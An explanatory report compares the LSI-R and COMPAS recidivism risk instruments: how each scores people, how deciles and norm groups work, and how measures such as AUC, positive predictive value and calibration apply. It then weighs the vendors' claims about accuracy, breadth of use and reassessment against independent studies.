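# LSI-R and COMPAS: vendors' claims about recidivism prediction and the independent tests

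## How the LSI-R and COMPAS score a person and how accuracy is measured

The Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R) and COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, are commercial questionnaires with scoring rules. Courts, jails, prisons, and probation and parole agencies use them to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime and to identify problems, such as drug use or unemployment, that supervision or treatment might address. Criminologists call tools with both uses risk/needs instruments. Multi-Health Systems (MHS), a test publisher, sells the LSI-R. Northpointe, an American company that has traded as equivant since 2017, sells COMPAS.

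*The Empirical Status of the Level of Service Inventory* (Vose, Cullen and Smith, 2008) divides the history of risk assessment into generations. In the first, officers and clinicians relied on their own judgement. The second used checklists made up mostly of criminal history, which predicted better but gave caseworkers nothing to work on, since nobody can undo a past conviction. The LSI-R belongs to the third generation, which combines static factors (those that cannot change, such as past convictions) with dynamic factors (those that can, such as employment, drug use and the company a person keeps). Northpointe places COMPAS in a fourth generation, by which it mainly means a wider range of scales and software that follows a case from intake to closure.

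The case for scoring rules in general is fairly strong. Vose and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 136 studies in which statistical prediction consistently beat clinical judgement. That analysis doesn't establish how accurate any one rule is, whether a rule that works in one state or at one stage of a case works as well in others, or whether scoring the same person again a year later improves the forecast. The vendors make favourable claims on all three points, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence.

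### The LSI-R: an interview and a sum

The Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta developed the original Level of Supervision Inventory in the early 1980s. *Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R)*, a fact sheet for agencies from the federal Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse, dates the revised version to 1995. By 2008 an estimated 900 correctional agencies in North America used some version of the inventory.

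A trained staff member interviews the person, which takes 30 to 45 minutes according to MHS and up to an hour according to Vose and colleagues. The interview is semi-structured, meaning the interviewer has set topics to cover but can reword questions and ask follow-up questions. Afterwards the interviewer marks 54 items in ten domains. The examples below come from the item list in Lowenkamp, Holsinger and colleagues (2004), *Assessing the Inter-rater Agreement of the Level of Service Inventory Revised*.

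| Domain | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history | 10 | Arrested under age 16 |
| Education/employment | 10 | Ever fired |
| Financial | 2 | Reliance upon social assistance |
| Family/marital | 4 | Criminal family/spouse |
| Accommodation | 3 | Three or more address changes last year |
| Leisure/recreation | 2 | Could make better use of time |
| Companions | 5 | Some criminal friends |
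| Alcohol/drug problems | 9 | Drug problem, currently |
| Emotional/personal | 5 | Mental health treatment, present |
| Attitudes/orientation | 4 | Supportive of crime |

Some LSI-R items are answered yes or no, and on the others the interviewer rates the person's situation from 0 (very unsatisfactory) to 3 (satisfactory). Each yes, and each rating of 0 or 1, adds one point to the total score; other answers add nothing. MHS's standard bands are low (0–13), low/moderate (14–23), moderate (24–33), moderate/high (34–40) and high (41–54).

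Anyone can check this sum by hand. But every item counts the same, so poor use of spare time adds as much as a prior conviction, and a domain's influence depends on how many questions it has. Criminal history and education/employment together supply 20 of the 54 points, and finances supply two.

The mix of static and dynamic items also limits how far a total can fall. Most items describe things that can change, but points for criminal history, for ever having lost a job and for a past school suspension are permanent. If 14 of a person's 30 points are permanent, the total cannot drop below 14, the bottom of the low/moderate band, however well that person does.

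Agencies can adapt the bands. Washington State's corrections department combined the total with a measure of the harm a person had done to assign one of four supervision levels, according to *Washington's Offender Accountability Act*, a report by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP). MHS also supplies norms, which are scores from a reference population that an agency can compare with those of its own people. The US norms cover 19,481 prisoners and 4,240 parolees and probationers, and the Canadian norms cover 2,370 people from four Ontario institutions. The norms don't affect the standard risk band, which depends only on the raw total. MHS now advises buyers to consider a successor, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), which condenses the 54 items into 43 and adds ten sections for case management.

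### COMPAS: records, answers and a regression equation

Sources disagree on when COMPAS began. Northpointe's handbook for officers, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), gives 1998. *Behind-the-Scenes*, a later account of the company's newest product published under the name equivant, gives 1996, and the Public Safety Risk Assessment Clearinghouse's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)* gives 2004. The disagreement may be partly because COMPAS is a family of products that the company keeps revising. equivant (2017) distinguished COMPAS Core, for people living in the community or only recently removed from it, from COMPAS Reentry, for people who have been incarcerated for more than 18 months.

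COMPAS takes the current offence and criminal history from official records and gets other information from the person. Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012), which answers questions from agencies, describes three ways to collect the person's answers. The person can fill in the form alone, staff can read the questions aloud word for word, or staff can work them into a conversation. Northpointe argues that its fixed-choice answers leave less room for interviewers to disagree than the LSI-R's semi-structured interview does. The full questionnaire has 137 items and takes about an hour, but agencies can choose which scales to use.

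*Interview Questions*, a form that Livingston County, New York, printed from the vendor's software in May 2024, gives an idea of the content of the COMPAS questionnaire, although it does not carry the COMPAS name. The questions cover how many of the person's friends have ever been arrested (none, few, half or most), recent house moves, trouble paying bills and the chance of finding a job above the minimum wage. Later, the person agrees or disagrees with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal." Because people may lie or tick boxes at random, the COMPAS software runs three checks on the answers, which Northpointe set to flag the most suspect 5% to 10%.

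The LSI-R uses a single total both to predict recidivism and to guide treatment, whereas COMPAS uses separate scales. COMPAS Core has 41 scales, 16 of them specific to women. The needs scales describe a person's problems, such as substance abuse or lack of money, and the risk scales predict general recidivism, violent recidivism and misconduct before trial. Most of the 137 questions feed only the needs scales, as equivant stressed in its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018). The violence scale uses at most 26 of them, by the count in Rudin, Wang and Coker's *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). The two kinds of scale overlap slightly, because one needs scale, vocational and educational problems, is also an input to the violence score.

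Northpointe prints the equation for that score in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*. In tidier notation it reads:

violence score = − w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational/educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

"Noncompliance" means past failures under supervision. The minus signs lower the score of people who are older, or who were older at their first arrest. To set the weights, Northpointe followed people at probation intake or awaiting sentence for one to four years and measured how strongly each factor was associated with a later arrest for an offence against a person. It used a survival model, a form of regression that allows for differences in how long researchers followed each person. The general recidivism scale is also a weighted sum, but with different inputs, including criminal history and drug involvement. The guide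 shows every weight only as "w", without its value.

The guide gives an example of how much the weights matter. A man of 51 has two past arrests for misdemeanour assault and one each for domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence. His history-of-violence score is in the top decile, but his violence risk score is in the third decile because he was first arrested at 33 and has never failed under supervision. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, the same record would put him in the eighth decile, which counts as high. An unemployed young person with an early first arrest and past supervision failures can score medium or high without any violent arrests. The current offence is not part of the score because Northpointe found that it did not help to predict violence in general.

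Outsiders cannot verify any of this arithmetic, and evidence suggests that the printed equation is incomplete. Rudin and colleagues had COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, but not the answers to most of the questions. They reasoned that the lowest possible score at any age belongs to someone who has just been arrested for the first time and has the least risky value on everything else. If the equation simply multiplies age by a fixed weight, those lowest scores should fall on a straight line when plotted against age, but they fell on a curve. The argument assumes that the data include such a person at most ages, which Rudin and colleagues could check only for some of the inputs.

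*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, a 2020 rejoinder by Rudin, Wang and Coker, quotes Northpointe's reply that the equation is a "clearly informal description" for practitioners and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope. This reply nearly concedes the criticism. Northpointe added that every agency using the instrument can see all the risk variables and the scoring logic, but this access does not extend to the person being scored.

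The company has since released a revision, COMPAS-R, with fewer items. Equivant's *Risk Needs Assessments* page describes the revision's scoring method as "point-additive", which is closer to how the LSI-R works. According to equivant, customers had asked for weights they could explain. The same software suite also runs the LSI-R.

### From raw score to decile

The equation yields a raw score such as 0.3 or −1.8, which is hard for a probation officer to interpret on its own, so Northpointe converts it to a decile score from 1 to 10. The company ranks the members of a reference population, called the norm group, by raw score and divides them into ten groups of roughly equal size. A person's decile is the group into which their raw score would fall. If a person is in decile 4, about 30% of the norm group are in lower deciles and about 60% are in higher ones.

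These are the highest raw scores in each decile for the composite norm group of 7,381 people, from the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*:

| Decile | General recidivism | Violent recidivism | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.3 | −2.9 | Low |
| 2 | −0.9 | −2.5 | Low |
| 3 | −0.7 | −2.2 | Low |
| 4 | −0.4 | −2.0 | Low |
| 5 | −0.2 | −1.7 | Medium |
| 6 | 0.0 | −1.5 | Medium |
| 7 | 0.2 | −1.2 | Medium |
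| 8 | 0.4 | −1.0 | High |
| 9 | 0.6 | −0.6 | High |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 | High |

A general recidivism score of 0.1 is in decile 7, which is medium risk, and 0.3 is in decile 8, which is high risk. In the middle of the scale a decile spans about 0.2 points of raw score, while decile 10 runs from 0.6 to 1.9. A person who improves from 0.1 to −0.3 therefore drops two deciles, but a person who improves from 1.5 to 1.1 stays in decile 10, so deciles can hide progress.

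Some scales have too many tied scores to divide into tenths. On the history of noncompliance scale, 30% of the composite group score zero, and Northpointe puts all of them in decile 1.

A person's COMPAS score depends on the norm group as well as on their answers. The 2012 version came with eight norm groups, four for each sex: prison/parole, jail, probation and a composite of these. The default is the composite for the person's sex, but the agency can choose another. Northpointe drew the composite from assessments made in 2004 and 2005. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft by Wisconsin's corrections department, reports that 52.6% of the composite came from probation, 33.8% from state prisons and parole and 13.6% from jails. Six states contributed, each only for certain kinds of case. For instance, the probationers all came from New York and the jail cases from Michigan and Ohio.

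Wisconsin compared its own scores with those of the composite group, which mixes probationers with prisoners. Scores from 17,593 assessments in its community corrections division were consistently lower than the composite's, and scores from 3,546 assessments in its prisons were higher. These differences are expected with a mixed group, but they mean that a typical Wisconsin probationer looks low-risk and a typical prisoner high-risk partly because of who else is in the ranking. The draft recommended ranking people assessed in Wisconsin against each other from then on.

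A decile is therefore a rank, not a probability, so decile 7 does not mean a 70% chance of reoffending. Northpointe says that "decile scores can only be interpreted in a relative sense", and warns that a low decile in a very violent norm group may not mean a low risk of violence. Estimating the probability for a decile requires tracking how many people in it reoffend. DCJS, New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services, followed 16,303 people who began probation outside New York City in 2009. It found that 9.1% of those in decile 1 had a new arrest, compared with 64.1% in decile 10, so about a third of the people with the highest score had no new arrest. These percentages apply to New York probationers and can't be assumed to hold for other groups without testing.

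The label attached to a decile depends on the scale. Decile 5 on a risk scale is "medium", but on the substance abuse scale everything from 5 to 10 is "highly probable", so more than half of a population like the norm group would get that label. A sample Northpointe report dated August 2006 has risk bars at the top and a needs profile underneath, each with its own set of labels. Agencies can also move the boundaries. Northpointe suggests that a rural community might start "high" violence risk at decile 7, while a big city might keep it at 8 or consider 9. Staff can override the result, and the company expects them to do so in 8% to 15% of cases. Kroner and Derrick (2022) point out that instruments set their risk categories by different methods, so the same client may get different risk levels from different instruments.

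### What counts as reoffending

Researchers don't observe reoffending directly, so they measure recidivism by choosing a recorded event, usually rearrest, reconviction or return to prison, and counting the people who experience it within a chosen follow-up period. Among the LSI studies that Vose and colleagues reviewed, 26.6% of the outcome measures were reincarceration, 21.9% rearrest and 20.3% reconviction. The remainder included absconding, parole violations and failure to complete a programme.

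The base rate is the share of the whole group that reoffends by the chosen measure, and it depends on which outcome a study counts and how long it follows people. Rearrest rates are higher than reconviction rates because an arrest may never lead to a conviction. Return-to-prison rates partly reflect how strict parole officers are, because a parolee can be sent back for breaking a condition of release without committing a new crime. A longer follow-up records more events. Two studies of one instrument can have very different base rates for these reasons alone.

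### AUC, base rates and a worked example

The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. In the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS*, Northpointe labels values from 0.65 to 0.69 "modest to moderate" and values from 0.70 to 0.75 "moderate to strong".

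To interpret one person's high score, a judge or probation officer needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of people labeled "high risk" who reoffend, rather than those adjectives. It depends on the AUC, the agency's cutoff for "high risk", and the base rate of reoffending.

Suppose an agency scores 1,000 people, 300 of whom will reoffend, and flags everyone above a cut-off. It flags half of the 300 future reoffenders and a quarter of the other 700. Now suppose the agency wants to predict violent reoffending, which only 100 of the 1,000 will commit, and the flag performs equally well, picking out half of those 100 and a quarter of the other 900.

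| | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend (base rate) | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Rightly flagged | 150 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 225 |
| All flagged | 325 | 275 |
| Positive predictive value | 46% | 18% |
| Reoffend without a flag | 150 of 675 (22%) | 50 of 725 (7%) |

In the first case, a little under half of the flagged people go on to reoffend. In the second, fewer than one in five do, and the agency wrongly flags four or five people for every one it rightly flags as violent. This happens because there are fewer violent reoffenders to find and more people who can be wrongly flagged, even though the instrument is no worse at telling the two groups apart. If b is the base rate, s the share of reoffenders flagged and f the share of non-reoffenders flagged, the positive predictive value is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). When b falls and s and f stay the same, wrong flags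 make up more of the denominator and the positive predictive value falls.

The AUC is the same in both columns. It can be estimated by assuming that scores follow a bell curve in each group, with equal spread. A quarter of the non-reoffenders exceed the cut-off, so it lies 0.67 standard deviations above their average. Half of the reoffenders exceed it, so it is at their average. The two averages are therefore 0.67 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUC of about 0.68. This means that if each of the 300 reoffenders is paired with each of the other 700 people, the reoffender has the higher score in about 143,000 of the 210,000 pairs. By Northpointe's labels, the instrument is modest to moderate in both columns, although 46% of its flags are correct in one and 18% in the other.

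The results also depend on the cut-off. If the agency in the first column flags only people who score more than 1.5 standard deviations above the non-reoffenders' average, it flags about 108 people, of whom roughly 57% reoffend, and misses 239 of the 300 reoffenders. An AUC covers every possible cut-off, so it does not show which trade-off an agency has made.

Validation studies also report the percentage of correct predictions and the correlation, r, between scores and outcomes, and both need the same care. In the first column, the flag is correct for 675 people out of 1,000, whereas flagging nobody would be correct for 700. Most of the older LSI studies report r instead of an AUC. Like the positive predictive value, r changes with the base rate. Under the bell-curve assumption, the instrument in the example would have an r of about 0.30 for any offence and about 0.20 for violence, with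 an AUC of 0.68 for both. Differences in r between studies with different outcomes may therefore reflect different base rates.

### Calibration, validation and reliability

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Doubling the expected reoffending rate for every score would make accurate forecasts wrong but leave the AUC unchanged. Calibration measures whether expected rates match actual ones, for example whether about 30% of people with an expected rate of 30% reoffend. LSI-R totals and COMPAS deciles are not reoffending rates, so a researcher has to attach an expected rate to each score before comparing it with what happened. DCJS did this for the COMPAS recidivism scale in its probation sample and found that expected and actual rearrest rates matched closely.

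Validation means checking scores against later outcomes. It should use people other than those whose records shaped the instrument, because an equation usually fits the data that produced it better than it fits new data. In a local validation, an agency tests the instrument on its own population. Staff, policing, record-keeping and base rates differ from place to place, so a good result in Michigan is only indirect evidence of how well an instrument predicts in New Jersey. The CSG Justice Center, part of the Council of State Governments, advises agencies to establish inter-rater reliability before they start using an instrument and to run a local evaluation of it.

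Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different staff give the same person the same score. It matters most for the LSI-R, where the interviewer interprets the answers. Lowenkamp and colleagues tested it on 167 correctional staff in a large western state who had just finished three days of training. Each scored the same written description of one offender. The medium/high band was chosen by 143 of them (86%), moderate by 19, high by three and low/moderate by two. Average agreement was above 85% in nine of the ten domains but only 61.5% on the two financial items, where many raters marked that they did not have enough information.

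About one rater in seven put an identical case in a different band from the majority. The test was easy in one respect, as Lowenkamp and colleagues acknowledge, because every rater worked from the same written information, whereas in practice two interviewers would draw different information out of the same person. But the raters were beginners who had scored only two cases before, and they might agree more with practice.

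Test-retest reliability is how closely a person's scores match when they are assessed twice and nothing important has changed. Researchers usually report it as the correlation (r) between the two sets of scores. Northpointe cites an independent study of California prisoners in which the average was 0.88 for the COMPAS scales and 0.64 for the LSI-R scales. If each score is a true value plus random error, the typical gap between two scores of an unchanged person is √(2(1 − r)) standard deviations, or about 0.5 at 0.88 and 0.85 at 0.64. These are averages over separate scales, and a total built from many items is usually more stable than the separate scales.

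Noise of this size matters when an agency reassesses a person some months later, because the difference between the two scores, called the change score, includes both real change and error. A five-point drop in an LSI-R total may come from a new job and sobriety, or from a more lenient interviewer. Researchers can tell these apart only by checking whether people whose scores fell later reoffend less than people who started with the same score and stayed there.

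## What the vendors claim about accuracy, breadth of use and reassessment

Northpointe made its case for COMPAS in 2012, in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* and a collection of answers to agencies' questions. MHS makes its public case for the LSI-R in shop pages, brochures and blog posts, and refers buyers to a technical manual for the studies. Northpointe's documents contain many more figures, so outsiders can check more of its claims.

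### Northpointe's table of AUCs

In the guide, Northpointe lists AUCs from seven follow-up studies. It tested the general recidivism scale against any arrest, felony arrest, noncompliance and return to prison, and the violence scale against arrest for an offence against a person. Each study covered one to four of these outcomes. The two 2011 Michigan studies counted convictions instead of arrests.

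| Study | Year | People | AUCs, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan corrections department, pilot | 2008 | 561 | 0.652–0.723 |
| New York parole, pilot | 2008 | 553 | 0.652–0.728 |
| New York probation, pilot | 2009 | 987 | 0.730 (one outcome) |
| New York probation | 2009 | 2,328 | 0.707–0.742 |
| California, people leaving prison | 2010 | 25,009 | 0.650–0.700 |
| Michigan, people leaving prison | 2011 | 25,347 | 0.690–0.720 |
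| Michigan probation | 2011 | 21,101 | 0.670–0.740 |

Twelve of the 19 AUCs are 0.70 or higher, so Northpointe's conclusion that the scales "generally" reach its moderate-to-strong range is a fair summary of the table. Three of the studies followed more than 20,000 people each, so chance should have little effect on their results.

Northpointe ran the Michigan and New York studies itself. The California figures, which include the lowest AUC in the table, come from Farabee, Zhang, Roberts and Yang. When agencies asked whether an independent source had evaluated COMPAS, Northpointe answered that two journals had published peer-reviewed work on it. Peer review does not make an evaluation independent, because reviewers judge a paper without collecting new data, and Northpointe's own researchers did the study in at least one of those articles.

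For the 2,328 New York probation cases, Northpointe reports slightly lower AUCs in the same answers (0.68 to 0.71) than in the guide (0.707 to 0.742). Part of the gap may arise because the guide uses the violence scale for offences against a person, while the answers use the general scale.

Northpointe built both scales on people at probation intake or awaiting sentence, and the scales seem to predict slightly better for these groups. The seven AUCs from probation average 0.72, and the nine from parole and from people leaving prison in New York, Michigan and California average 0.69. Because the studies measured different outcomes, this gap only weakly suggests that accuracy is lower at later stages of a case.

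Northpointe also says in the guide that COMPAS "generally meets or exceeds" the AUCs of competitors such as the LSI. The claim looks strongest for violence, which COMPAS predicts with a separate scale. For that scale, Northpointe reports AUCs of 0.73 for New York parolees and 0.72 for 5,889 New York probationers, both over two years. The LSI-R gives a single total score, for which the guide cites AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for felony and violent recidivism among Washington State prisoners, and 0.65 for violent recidivism in a German study by Dahle (2006).

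Those LSI-R figures come from different people, though. Dahle studied 307 people in prison in West Berlin in 1976, and Northpointe ran its New York parole pilot in 2006. Northpointe concedes in the guide that the AUCs of rival instruments vary with the population, the follow-up and the outcome. It also cites AUCs of 0.76 and 0.77 for a competitor, the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, higher than any in the COMPAS table. To show that COMPAS matches or beats the LSI-R, researchers would have to score the same people with both instruments and count the same outcome over the same period.

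Elsewhere, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* treats the LSI-R as a "gold standard" rather than a rival. Northpointe reports that matching COMPAS and LSI-R scales correlated at 0.48 to 0.64 among California prisoners and calls this very strong evidence that its scales measure what they should. At those correlations, one scale accounts for 23% to 41% of the variation in the other, so the two instruments must often disagree about which problems a person has.

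Northpointe's answer to one unfavourable study is more convincing. Fass, Heilbrun, DeMatteo and Fretz (2008) concluded that the accuracy of COMPAS varied widely by ethnicity. Northpointe objected that they had outcomes for only 276 people, and that only one white person among these had reoffended. One case is too few to estimate accuracy. But the small sample doesn't show that COMPAS is equally accurate across groups either. Northpointe bases that claim on its own Michigan studies, in which it found no significant differences. That finding is persuasive only if the groups were large enough for a real difference to show up.

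All of these figures measure how well an instrument ranks people by risk. *What is Validation?*, a guide for practitioners from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, explains performance in terms of both discrimination, which the AUC measures, and calibration. Northpointe's table has no calibration figures, so it doesn't show a judge how often people in decile 8 reoffend.

### What counts as a good AUC

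Under Northpointe's 2012 labels, an AUC of 0.65 counted as "modest to moderate". In January 2018 the company, by then called equivant, responded to critics who had found that untrained volunteers predicted reoffending in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS did. It said the finding confirmed that COMPAS had "good predictability" and matched "the increasingly accepted AUC standard of 0.70". Seven of the 19 AUCs in the 2012 table fall below that standard.

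equivant's *3 Things We Should Be Talking About*, an undated post that was online in May 2024, gives a lower threshold. According to equivant, researchers recommend that an instrument "yield accurate predictions at least 65% of the time". This looks like a paraphrase of an AUC of 0.65, but that AUC would mean that the instrument correctly ranks 65% of pairs in which one person reoffended and the other did not, not that 65% of its predictions come true.

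If 30% of people reoffend, an agency that flags nobody is right 70% of the time. That clears equivant's 65% threshold, although the AUC is only 0.5. To illustrate the threshold, equivant describes an assessment that claimed a man would reoffend within three months of release, but COMPAS gives a decile rather than a yes-or-no forecast of that kind.

In the same post, equivant advises buyers not to accept the word "validated", or even "nationally validated", without asking how the test worked, whether independent researchers reviewed it and whether anyone normed the instrument on a local population. That advice applies to equivant's own *Risk Needs Assessments* page, where it calls COMPAS "nationally validated" and its whole library of tools "proven to predict risk and needs" without giving a figure for either claim.

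The announcement of COMPAS-R Core, the shorter revision with clear item weights, gives no accuracy figure, though equivant calls it "the most streamlined, transparent, user-friendly, and rigorous" instrument available. The AUCs from 2012 are for the older scales. A form with fewer items and new weights is a new predictor, and equivant would need to follow up people scored with it before anyone could tell whether the simpler arithmetic reduces accuracy.

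### MHS on long-term prediction

Northpointe claims only that its studies are good evidence for outcomes between one and two years after assessment. In an undated blog post, *Do the Level of Service Tools Provide Long-Term Insights?*, MHS says that follow-ups in the research ran from three to 20 years and that the link between score and reoffending "remained strong".

The post describes eleven studies, including one that followed 26,450 people in Ontario for four years and another that followed 19,344 probationers in Nebraska for five and a half. It cites Dahle's Berlin study as evidence for the LSI-R because the LSI-R's accuracy over two, five and ten years was comparable to findings elsewhere. Northpointe cites the same study to show that COMPAS compares well with the LSI-R. Another German study followed 525 women for an average of eight years after they left forensic psychiatric care.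 The longest follow-up in the post is ten years, unless some of these women account for the 20 years.

MHS describes the results "in general terms", without AUCs, and some of its descriptions are weaker than its conclusion. It says that the Nebraska study found "moderate" predictive validity and that in New Jersey, where researchers followed 900 parolees for three years, the LSI-R predicted recidivism significantly above chance. It acknowledges that the New Jersey researchers had concerns about how strong the relationship was. Even a weak predictor can score significantly above chance. In a group of 900 people of whom half reoffend, an AUC of 0.55 would usually be enough. Only five of the eleven studies tested the LSI-R itself. The others used the LS/CMI or Ontario's version of the inventory.

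MHS says on its shop page, *Level of Service Inventory-Revised*, that the LSI-R has "strong reliability and validity". It lists seven kinds of study in support, including inter-rater reliability and face validity (whether the questions look sensible), but not predictive validity. MHS's *Executive Summary Report* (2022) is more guarded about the successor instrument, the LS/CMI. It calls the research on the LS/CMI's accuracy strong, but also encourages more work on weights, cut-offs and officer bias to improve the instrument's predictions.

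Strong prediction after ten years would also be hard to reconcile with the reason for including dynamic items, which is that circumstances such as jobs, friends and drug use change. If an old score still ranks people well, either those circumstances changed less than one would expect or the permanent items, such as past convictions, account for most of the prediction. MHS, however, suggests that criminal history may become less predictive over time. Separate AUCs for the static and dynamic items at each length of follow-up would help to show which explanation is right.

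### Settings, outcomes and countries

MHS says on the shop page that the LSI-R helps to predict parole outcome, success in halfway houses, misconduct in prison and recidivism in people aged 16 and over. These events have different base rates and different agencies record them, so accuracy in predicting one is weak evidence of accuracy in predicting another. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's federal profiles, *Level of Service / Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)* and the *Risk Assessment Tool Profile* for COMPAS, list general recidivism as the only outcome predicted.

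MHS puts more emphasis on geographic reach. Its *Level of Service Suite*, a document from June 2026, maps 301 organisations that use the inventories, with 250 in North America, one in South America and 50 across the Caribbean, Europe, Asia, and Australia and Oceania. Of these, 230 use an adult version and 71 use the youth version, the YLS/CMI. The North American count is far below the estimate of 900 agencies there in 2008, perhaps because MHS counts a whole state department as one organisation. The map shows that the inventories are used in many places, which is not evidence that they predict well there.

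MHS lists references, without results, for 40 studies from 16 countries, including Pakistan, Singapore and Norway. About a third concern young people. Only eight name the full LSI-R in their titles, and four of those are American: one on probationers and parolees in Iowa, one on drug-involved offenders in Pennsylvania, one on women in Texas who had sexually offended and one on serious violent offenders in Washington.

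Several relevant studies are missing:

- Barnoski and Aos (2003), who tested the LSI-R on Washington State prisoners and found the AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 that Northpointe quotes.
- The New Jersey study of parolees, by Ostermann and Herrschaft (2013).
- The 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of the Level of Service family by Olver, Stockdale and Wormith.
- An Ontario study by Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2015), in which the LS/CMI predicted violence less accurately for Indigenous people than for others.
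- *Accuracy of Five Risk Appraisal Instruments in Predicting Institutional Misconduct* by Kroner and Mills (2001), who tested the LSI-R on one of the outcomes that MHS advertises.

MHS says that its list is not comprehensive and that the studies are examples. Its blog post also discusses the New Jersey and Ontario studies, including their weak points. But a selection of studies can't show how often an instrument performs poorly in a new place. The list also lacks *Validating the Minnesota Level of Supervision/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*, a 2026 analysis of 131,899 assessments, perhaps because it is so recent. The paper starts from the premise that assessment tools perform differently in new jurisdictions. MHS partly agrees, saying in a summary on its blog page *Case Management* that global use of the LS/CMI depends on "disciplined localization, not informal adaptation".

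Northpointe sells different forms of COMPAS for different stages of the justice process. equivant's *Northpointe Suite* (2017) offers COMPAS Core, COMPAS Reentry, a women's module, a youth module for ages 12 to 17, a pretrial module and a decision tree for classifying jail inmates. An April 2019 notice for equivant's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) describes modules for pretrial, jail, probation, prison, parole and community corrections. Core covers the previous 12 months of a person's life, and Reentry covers their upcoming return to the community. Agencies can also pick scales within a module. In Northpointe's example, a pretrial office uses only the scales for failure to appear in court, while a probation office starts with the two recidivism scales and completes the rest for people who score medium or high.

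Matching the form to the stage is sensible, but each form then needs its own evidence. According to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019), Northpointe developed its second pretrial release scale on 2,831 felony defendants in a single county (Kent County, Michigan), all of whom the court had released, most of them under supervision. The data therefore include no outcomes for people whom judges kept in jail, and a county that releases more defendants, or supervises fewer of them, would be using the scale on people unlike those in the sample. The evidence fits use in custody even less well. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* reports that COMPAS has a scale for misconduct in jails and prisons, but that most validations have tested recidivism after release.

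Both companies say their instruments suit women, but for different reasons. Northpointe includes 16 extra needs scales for women in COMPAS Core, covering matters such as trauma and parental stress. MHS argues that one general instrument is enough, and cites the German study of female patients, in which adding such factors improved classification by only 2.2%. Its flyer *Address the Different Risks and Needs of Female Offenders with the LS/CMI* calls the LS/CMI the most effective tool for assessing violence and recidivism in women. Supporting that claim would require comparing several instruments on the same women. The flyer also advertises norms from more than 20,000 women, but these show how women score, not how often women with each score reoffend.

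Northpointe says that COMPAS works well across genders and ethnicities, but tells staff to use discretion with chronically mentally ill people and says that COMPAS is no substitute for specialised assessments of sexual offending or substance abuse. It also says that its many local studies found no "statistically significant" deviation from the national norm studies, though Wisconsin's comparison with the composite norm group found otherwise. Even places with the same spread of scores can have very different reoffending rates. Northpointe still recommends a local validation, "in case of any court challenges". In *Are Validated Assessments Worth the Hype?*, equivant also says that validated tools are more likely to stand up in court, and that it is always re-validating COMPAS around the country.

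### Scoring the same person again

Northpointe says in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* that agencies can use COMPAS Core at any point during supervision and for reassessment. It argues that risk scales should include dynamic factors "so that one can measure changes in risk of recidivism over time". But vocational and educational problems are the only input to its violence equation that a person can reduce. Age at first arrest is fixed, the histories of violence and noncompliance can only grow, and aging lowers the score whatever the person does. The general recidivism scale can reflect somewhat more change because its inputs include drug involvement.

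Northpointe suggests waiting at least eight to 12 months before a full reassessment. It reasons, sensibly, that an officer can put someone into a job or a treatment programme within weeks, but it takes longer to see whether the person keeps the job and stays sober. But if Core covers the previous 12 months, a reassessment after eight months includes four months that the first assessment already covered.

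Between full assessments, an agency can use the Case Supervision Review, a 23-item form that Northpointe built into every COMPAS site as an option and recommends completing every six months. The supervising officer fills it in without the client present, and the software recommends whether to raise or lower the level of supervision. This makes the review the form most likely to change how an agency treats someone midway through a case, but the AUCs in the guide are for the two recidivism scales. A separate test of the review should compare reoffending rates between people it recommends for lighter supervision and those it recommends for closer supervision.

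Both vendors save time by reusing old answers. In a COMPAS reassessment, the static answers carry over and staff ask only the dynamic questions again. According to MHS's *LS/CMI* (2024), the digital LS/CMI can fill in any previous answer that still applies, and it sends reminders when a follow-up is due. Carrying over past convictions removes a source of random error. Carrying over an answer about friends or drug use is riskier, because an officer in a hurry can leave an outdated answer unchanged, and the person then appears not to have changed. The digital version also updates the displayed risk level as the evaluator marks each item. MHS presents this as transparency, but it also lets an evaluator see which answer would move someone into another risk band.

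MHS makes the strongest claim about reassessment. For the older LSI-R it sells reports that compare up to four assessments of one person, and it says in its blog post that a reduction in the total score "resulted in lower rates of recidivism". The evidence is a study of 2,849 probationers and parolees in Iowa. Just before that, MHS makes the weaker claim that the change in risk level "was correlated with" recidivism. A person may score lower and stay out of trouble because they found steady work, moved away from old friends or got older, and the lower score would then reflect an improvement that the agency did not cause.

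Three findings could support reassessment. The second score might predict later reoffending better than the first, which would justify the second interview. The change between the two scores might improve prediction beyond the second score alone, which would justify comparative reports. And treatment that lowers scores might also lower reoffending, as "resulted in" implies. To test the last of these, researchers would need to assign treatment at random, or find a comparison group nearly as good as a randomized one, and then check whether reoffending fell most among the people whose scores the treatment had lowered.

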